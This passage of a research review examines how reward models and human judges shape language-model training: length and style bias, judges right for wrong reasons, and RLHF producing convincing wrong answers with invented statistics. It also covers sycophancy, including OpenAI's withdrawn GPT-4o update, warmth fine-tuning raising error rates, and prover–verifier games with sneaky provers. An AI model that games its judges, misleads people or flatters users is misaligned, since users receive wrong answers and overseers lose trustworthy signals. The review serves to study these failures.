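The evidence that RM-Bench predicts the results of training is modest. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and performance in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The researchers used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have raised the RM-Bench correlation.

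### Style control and length-controlled win rates

Human votes show a similar pattern. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns their votes into a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to this regression: length and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

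σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where β is a model's strength, z holds the style differences between the two answers and γ holds the fitted weights. Ranking the models by β alone then estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style. Each difference is relative, (A − B)/(A + B), so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. A final step puts the features on a common scale.

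Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equally good one 56% of the time. This advantage is small in a single vote, but it was enough to reorder the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

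The adjustment can also remove real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. If the regression attributes part of that advantage to length, it underrates models that reason well. Attractive features left out of the regression still raise a model's score. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of controlled features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Style control therefore makes a preference score less dependent on certain features, but the score still doesn't measure correctness.

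AlpacaEval's correction for length works similarly. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to the judge model's choices, with terms for the model being evaluated, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places in the ranking.

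The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is evidence of better agreement with Arena's voters, who themselves favor longer answers, but it doesn't measure agreement with an answer key. The corrected win rate is also still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

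### Taking length out of the reward

Correcting leaderboard scores for length does not stop a policy trained on an uncorrected reward from learning to write longer answers. Developers have therefore tried to remove the length bias from the reward, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data selected to reduce length bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was long, so a short wrong answer could beat it.

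Fein and colleagues reduced both biases without retraining the reward models. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and used the normalized difference p as the direction representing wordiness. Replacing each activation h with h − (p · h)p removes that direction before the model computes its score. The gap between long and short answers shrank, and the model stayed accurate on the concise ones. The same method reduced a bias against hedged answers, but it worked poorly on biases toward flattery and toward the writing style of particular language models.

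Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat prompts with the reward

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

using λ = 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

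Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy trained to be brief drops hedges because they take up words and reward models score confident answers higher. This explains the rise in confidence better than the 15-point loss of accuracy, since a model can drop a hedge and still give the right answer. Perhaps the shorter answers also left out sentences that would have helped the model recall a fact.

An ordinary test of the corrected reward model can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models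 ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a larger length bias than before the correction. For one reward model, picking its highest-scoring answer to each mathematics problem was 3.6 points less accurate after the correction.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model will help, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same correction can improve one starting policy and harm another while every score on the fixed test stays identical. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting, but it has a practical implication. To find out what a reward model trains a policy to do, one has to optimize against it and examine the resulting answers.

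### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before they choose an answer, which makes it possible to check the reasons as well as the verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is clinical. A judge that picks the first because of its bullets gets the right verdict for a wrong reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. They define it as a rate:

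spurious correctness = (right verdicts with a wrong reason) / (all right verdicts).

Their stricter "fidelity score" is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. It equals label accuracy (the share of pairs with the right verdict) multiplied by one minus the spurious correctness.

Gemini 3 Pro decided whether a reason was right by comparing it with a reference explanation that it had written itself. It based the explanation on three people's comments for HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and on the verdict alone for two other benchmarks. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators on 53 examples (an F1 score of 0.90), but the method favors Gemini 3 Pro because it compares that model's reasons with its own explanations. Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of any model, which is consistent with this bias.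 Vague reasons also count as wrong, so a high rate of spurious correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a judge relies on formatting.

Lai and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, using two judges with almost the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. Spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B but 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The policy received +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B. Answers much longer than the comparison answer automatically received −1, so the policy can't have exploited the judge simply by padding its final answers.

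They also trained two kinds of judge. They rewarded one kind for every correct verdict, and the other, R-Align, only when a second model also accepted the judge's reason for the verdict. The table shows each judge's scores on HelpSteer3 and the benchmark scores of the policy trained with it.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
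| None (starting policy) | – | – | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 72.9 | 45.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| 8B trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B as released | 74.1 | 40.0 | 64.1 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
| 14B trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 64.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 55.9 |
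| 14B trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 60.2 |

The policy lost 9.3 points on AIME 2025 when the 8B judge was trained only on verdicts, and 3.4 points when the judge was also trained on reasons. It did slightly better with the released judge, which had no extra training. Training on reasons therefore seems to have prevented harm that training on verdicts alone would have caused. The judge's rate of spurious correctness doesn't explain this harm well, because training on verdicts barely changed that rate on HelpSteer3.

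The policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge also had the lowest IFBench score, 5.1 points below where it started, whereas training with the judge as released raised it by 3 points. Evidently, training with a judge that gives better reasons can still make a policy worse at following exact instructions.

Lai and colleagues' main evidence for the fidelity score is its correlation with the trained policies' average score on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3 the correlation was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. These figures appear to be based on only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, so label accuracy looks weak mostly because of one judge.

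The eight-benchmark average also mixes judged quality with checkable correctness. On the three benchmarks that test conversation, the six policies gained between 12 and 22 points on average. On the other five, which have checkable answers, all six ended below the starting policy, by between 0.6 and 4.1 points on average. Across the six judges, the correlation with the checkable average is about 0.3 for the fidelity score and 0.4 for label accuracy, but with so few judges, neither is distinguishable from zero. R-Align is therefore good evidence that checking reasons raises judged quality, but much weaker evidence that it protects correctness.

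### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

A simpler way to get a better reward model is to train a larger one. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, then used each to train the same 7B reasoning model. RewardBench scores rose only from 92.0 to 95.2 with reward model size, but the resulting reasoning models differed more than this suggests. The one trained with the 7B reward model earned more reward largely by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score was much lower with style control than without. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed far more stable, and the style-controlled score was the highest of the four.

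The effect on correctness was smaller. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the 7B model, and code scores differed by less than one point. Programming answers may offer less room for the stylistic habits that the 7B model rewards.

Training with the 7B reward model, a weak judge, also tended to collapse. With a KL penalty and a loss averaged over whole answers, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 550. Limiting extreme rewards as well moved it to step 950. The later checkpoint scored 2.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, but 0.8 points lower on Arena-Hard with style control and 2.0 points lower on AIME 2025. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they are what one would expect if the extra training mostly improved style.

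Even with the 72B model, Wang and colleagues left mathematics to a later stage after the 2% loss on AIME 2025 described earlier. That stage used a verifier, which they considered more reliable for mathematics. They also avoided prompts unlike the reward model's training data because these often made training unstable.

### Does a better judge remove the trade-off?

In theory, a better judge can remove the trade-off. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, accuracy falls at first only if the reward for correctness is less than 0.4 times the reward for polish. A judge with a ratio above 0.4 raises accuracy from the start instead of only delaying a loss. In practice, this depends on whether a judge without an answer key can keep the ratio above 0.4 as the policy changes.

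Strong judge models can often recognize wrong answers without an answer key. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers from a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compressed versions of it. On forty difficult math and programming problems, correct answers averaged 6.07 out of 7 and wrong ones 2.45. No wrong answer got a 6 or higher. By contrast, the older *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Better judges may explain part of the difference, but the older work compared scores on whole benchmarks, not ratings of single answers.

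Kaplan's policy was not trained for the judge's approval, however, and training changes which errors the judge has to detect. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge accepts all of those but only one in ten of the wrong ones. Training that eliminates every rejected answer raises accuracy from 50% to 91% (0.50/0.55). The judge accepts all the remaining errors, so correctness earns no further reward, and further training follows any preference the judge has for style. If the judge accepted only one wrong answer in a hundred, accuracy would reach 99% before correctness stopped earning reward.

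On this account, the trade-off returns at a higher level of accuracy when the judge is better, but a fixed judge can't rule it out. This would also explain why a reward model may improve a weak policy's mathematics but make a strong policy's worse. A direct test would use one reward model to train policies of different strengths on the same mathematics problems, and record how often it scores each policy's wrong answers above its correct ones as training proceeds.

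## Answers that please or persuade without being right

A judge that accepts some wrong answers also rewards whatever made them acceptable, so training can produce answers that please or persuade without being right. Answers can become more convincing while their accuracy stays the same. They can also become sycophantic, favoring a user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy. A warm tone can come with more errors too, even when the user has stated no belief.

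Researchers measure persuasion by counting how many wrong answers judges accept. To measure sycophancy, they ask the same question with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt and compare accuracy. To measure the effect of warmth, they change the tone of the training answers and compare accuracy on plain questions. The distinction matters when choosing judges, because a judge who doesn't share the user's belief has little reason to like an answer that agrees with it, but can still be convinced by a well-made argument for a wrong answer.

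### More approval at the same accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY reading question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The second used programming problems from APPS, with an average of 34 tests each.

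For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with either a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, or a task-specific one, trained on people's ratings of answers to such questions. For the programs, they used Deepseek-Coder-7B but had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63).

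People then judged answers written before and after the reinforcement learning, for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer.

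| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable rewards that discusses the experiment.

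These changes are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Let R be the share of all answers that are right and approved, W the share that are wrong and approved, and C the accuracy. Approval is R + W. The judges' error rate is (C − R) + W, since they err by rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. The two add up to C + 2W, so with the general reward model

change in W = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in C) / 2 = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3.

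Wrong answers therefore got 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. If accuracy in programming didn't change, wrong programs got essentially all of the 14.3 points of extra approval there.

The judges took as much care after the model was trained as they had before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors, depending on the setting.

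Their comments help explain why. Before the reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some defended one choice at the start and the other at the end. Afterward the arguments were more consistent and cited invented statistics or carefully selected fragments of the passage. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they avoided the edge-case errors that judges look for first. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the judge's first test.

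As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for true correctness. On 160 of the questions, accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than before. This reward did nothing to improve the arguments for the reading answers, and the judges often marked themselves unsure. Someone who tracked only approval would have missed a real improvement. (Training can also reward solutions for being easy to check, which this control did not.)

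### Stories cut short

The models in the reading task had little chance of becoming more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut each story to about a tenth of its length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

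A reward model without access to the story has almost no way to favor right answers. Its scores have close to zero covariance with correctness, so by the basic calculation, training on them should barely change accuracy. It can still favor arguments that sound good, so persuasion is the main thing left for the trained model to learn. The control with the true reward doesn't rule this out, because it tests the training algorithm rather than whether the reward models had access to the story.

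Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain depended on the full stories.

In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. But hurried people judge better with the story than without it. Before reinforcement learning, the team's own judges got 57–59% of the reading verdicts right in three minutes, and a reward model that good would have pushed accuracy upward.

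The critique undermines only part of the original finding. The human judges had the full story but little time, and arguments selected by a judge without the story also persuaded them. The rerun included no human judges, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. In the programming experiment, the experimental code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although its reward imitated human checking rather than modeling human preferences.

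### Agreement in preference data and reward models

Persuasion works on any judge, but training rewards sycophancy only if judges prefer answers that match the user's views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

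The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, was tested on 266 misconceptions. It scored an answer that agreed with the user's mistake higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much the model favored agreement, because the corrections explained nothing, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

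Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their wrong choices are better evidence that wrong answers persuaded them than that they liked being agreed with.

How much this matters in training depends on the policy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always prefers the truth, this fell to about 25%, so truthful answers were available for most of these questions and the reward model often selected sycophantic ones instead.

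With an ordinary model, the same reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes, although this tendency grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favor agreement with a false belief on only a minority of prompts. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

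A model should agree with a user who is right, but none of these measurements shows how often agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded whether the user's claim was valid. A judge model scored how far each answer agreed with the user, and its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less.

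| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favored agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which means much of their preference was justified. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters compare answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles explain part of the difference. This is plausible because a voter's own beliefs are at stake, but the three datasets also contain different questions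 and answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the role.

The overall preference for agreement is weak, but training can amplify it. When two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, a reward gap of 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model learned only this gap, ideal training at strength 5 would turn a policy that agrees half the time into one that agrees about 85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even data in which most agreement is justified could teach a general link between agreement and reward.

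They also tested whether a judge model's instructions can produce sycophancy. They selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. Randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, so the 2.95-point difference is closer to a worst case than to a typical effect. By comparison, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without any training.

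### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A reward for pleasing users contributed to a public failure in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

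The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer, and two new signals each add 0.12. Flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.08 points if only one signal is added, but raises it by 0.04 if both are, so training begins to favor it. A developer who tested each signal separately would not find the problem.

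OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations, which include mathematics, coding and chat, generally showed good results and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none identified sycophancy, and no release test measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and now calls this the wrong decision.

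The case is good evidence that judged quality can rise while a model gets worse in a way that nobody is measuring. It shows little about how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because several changes took effect at the same time. The account also gives no figures for accuracy. A model can do well on mathematics and coding tests and still be severely sycophantic, because the questions in those tests seldom include a mistaken belief to agree with.

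### Warm models and their errors

Tone can affect accuracy even when training includes no reward for pleasing anyone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to sound warmer. They took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, and fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers.

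The 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the full rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend would, with empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we". It had to keep all factual details, equations and code unchanged without making the answer much longer. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that it had done so.

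They then asked each model open-ended questions with known answers. In some versions they added a sentence about the user's feelings or relationship to the model, or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Extra errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
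| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| All four, nothing added | 7.4 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| All four, user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| All four, wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average for any of the four tasks and so must come from particular models or conditions.

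The warm models made about 7 points more errors when the question contained no belief and 11 points more when it contained a wrong one, so sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of those 11 points. One warm answer to a trivia question about Scottish politics began by apologizing for an earlier mix-up and telling the user they were absolutely right. The model had apparently learned to use such phrases even when there was nothing to apologize for or agree with.

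Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter (734 characters versus 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The four larger models therefore probably did not lose general ability. A developer who ran only these two standard tests would have missed the problem.

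In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with answers in a cold style, which was direct, concise and free of emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. The researchers appear to have made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewriting should also be in the cold answers, so those mistakes are unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors.

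The control isn't perfect, because cold answers differ from warm ones in directness and brevity as well as warmth, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version. But instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to raise their error rates, which fine-tuning can't explain. This effect was smaller and less consistent.

The models were trained to imitate rewritten answers, and no judge compared warm answers with cold ones during training. The study therefore doesn't show that people or reward models prefer warm answers that are wrong, or that rewarding warmth would cause the same errors. Imitation did not penalize the models' own mistakes, whereas a preference reward might if the judge noticed them. But reinforcement learning could also push warmth well beyond the training examples. The effect of rewarding warmth could be smaller or larger than in this study,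 and measuring it would take a training run that rewards warmth and tracks accuracy.

The cause is also uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one also learns the other. Alternatively, earlier preference training may have already linked warmth with agreement. Neither account explains well why warm models also got more trivia questions wrong when there was nobody to contradict.

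### The advice that people liked best

Even when advice contains accurate facts, the style people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, they could ask for advice in one of eight styles and then change their answer. Advice raised their average accuracy from 56% to 72%.

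Participants liked "alternative framing" best, which surrounds the relevant facts with distracting context, and one praised it as quick and uncomplicated. It raised accuracy by about 10 points, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 points, and stating the key evidence directly also gave a large, significant gain, but both ranked in the middle for preference. Deliberately absurd advice raised accuracy by about 18 points, perhaps because it made people suspicious. Confidence rose with every style, including Socratic questions, which did not improve accuracy.

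This is weak evidence of a gap between preference and usefulness. The researchers wrote the non-direct advice by hand, and each style came with its own five claims, so a style could look helpful because its claims were easy to settle. The statistical tests account for differences between participants but not for the small number of claims. The favorite style's 10-point gain was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the style was useless. No model was trained on these preferences, so the study measures only a bias that training might pick up.

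### When checking is hard

These findings suggest a general argument that human approval must diverge from truth wherever answers are hard to check. Judges who can't tell a true answer from a false one approve of both equally. Training can therefore raise approval only by improving what judges can see, and a model that gets better at looking right will get more of its errors accepted.

Training on judges' approval can improve accuracy even when answers are hard to check. Suppose judges approve right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. By the covariance formula, training on their approval initially changes accuracy, C, at the rate C(1 − C)(t − f). Difficult checking brings t and f closer together, which slows learning, but accuracy still rises at first as long as t is larger. If t is 0.55 and f is 0.50, for example, the judges are barely better than chance, but training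 on their verdicts still helps initially. However, when checking is hard, approval can rise much faster than accuracy, so it becomes a poor measure of progress.

The greater danger is that training can shrink or reverse t − f, the gap between how often judges approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones. When half the answers are right, as they roughly were in the reading task, this gap equals 1 minus twice the judges' error rate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 18 points to 4 with the general reward model, and from 14 points to −17 with the task-specific one. After the task-specific training, people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so further training on their verdicts would have lowered accuracy. But those models had learned from judges who didn't have the story. When both sides had the story, training on a reward model's approval raised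 accuracy by 23 points, so the gap does not have to close.

Giving judges more time should help in some tasks. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people per question working without a time limit, so the hurried judgments diverged from careful human ones. At an ordinary reading speed, a judge can read about a fifth of a passage in three minutes. The obstacle is the labor required. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons, which would take about 1,900 hours at three minutes each and 13,000 hours at twenty. Extra time also does little for judges who have nothing to consult, like the crowdworkers who compared answers about misconceptions.

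The evidence on expert judges is thinner. The students who checked programs were experienced in Python, but they accepted 48% of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability, so better programmers might have caught more. At OpenAI, expert testers noticed something that the user tests had missed, but the company based its decision on the users' approval.

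Assistance for judges has mixed results. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, a direct statement of the relevant evidence clearly improved people's verdicts, but people had already marked that evidence in the dataset. An assistant that has to find the evidence itself may miss it or be wrong. The programming judges could run their own tests but were still misled, because the training reward had favored programs that pass simple tests. They needed harder tests than people usually think of.

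Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activations. A method that scored 99.3% on a model with a planted flaw (where 50% is chance) did little better than chance on their model. Their model's activations may contain no sign that its answers are wrong, which would leave the method nothing to detect.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler way to help a reward model, putting a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting answers by these scores gave fewer sycophantic ones, though still far more than selecting with the ideal judge. None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of assisted people and then counted the wrong answers that still got through.

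## Readable solutions and clear explanations

Training for correctness alone can make answers more accurate without raising their approval rate much, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. One remedy is to reward a model for solutions that are both correct and easy to check. The resulting loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax, was about 20 points in the first major experiment and close to zero in some later ones.

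### One solution, four properties

Suppose a model has to work out how much change Ana gets from $20 after buying four pens at $3 each. It writes: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars. The change is 20 − 14 = 8 dollars."

The final answer is correct, because the pens cost $12. The solution is readable, since anyone can follow it. It is also checkable, meaning a reader can tell from the text whether the reasoning is valid, and a careful reader will find two errors. But it probably isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't describe how the model got its answer. Since 20 − 14 is 6, the 8 most likely came from a correct calculation that the model never wrote down.

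This solution would get full marks when graded against an answer key. If the model had written only "8", the answer would be just as correct, but a reader would have to solve the problem again to check it. Training for one of these properties therefore doesn't guarantee the others.

### How a prover–verifier game works

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to write checkable solutions to grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct without seeing the answer key. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which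 it should write convincing but wrong ones.

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions that the answer key has marked right or wrong. It learns from pairs, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to score the correct solution higher. In the first round the solutions come from the untrained prover, and later ones add solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
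2. They freeze the verifier and train a fresh prover against it by reinforcement learning, in both roles. The sneaky prover's successes then become training examples for the next verifier.

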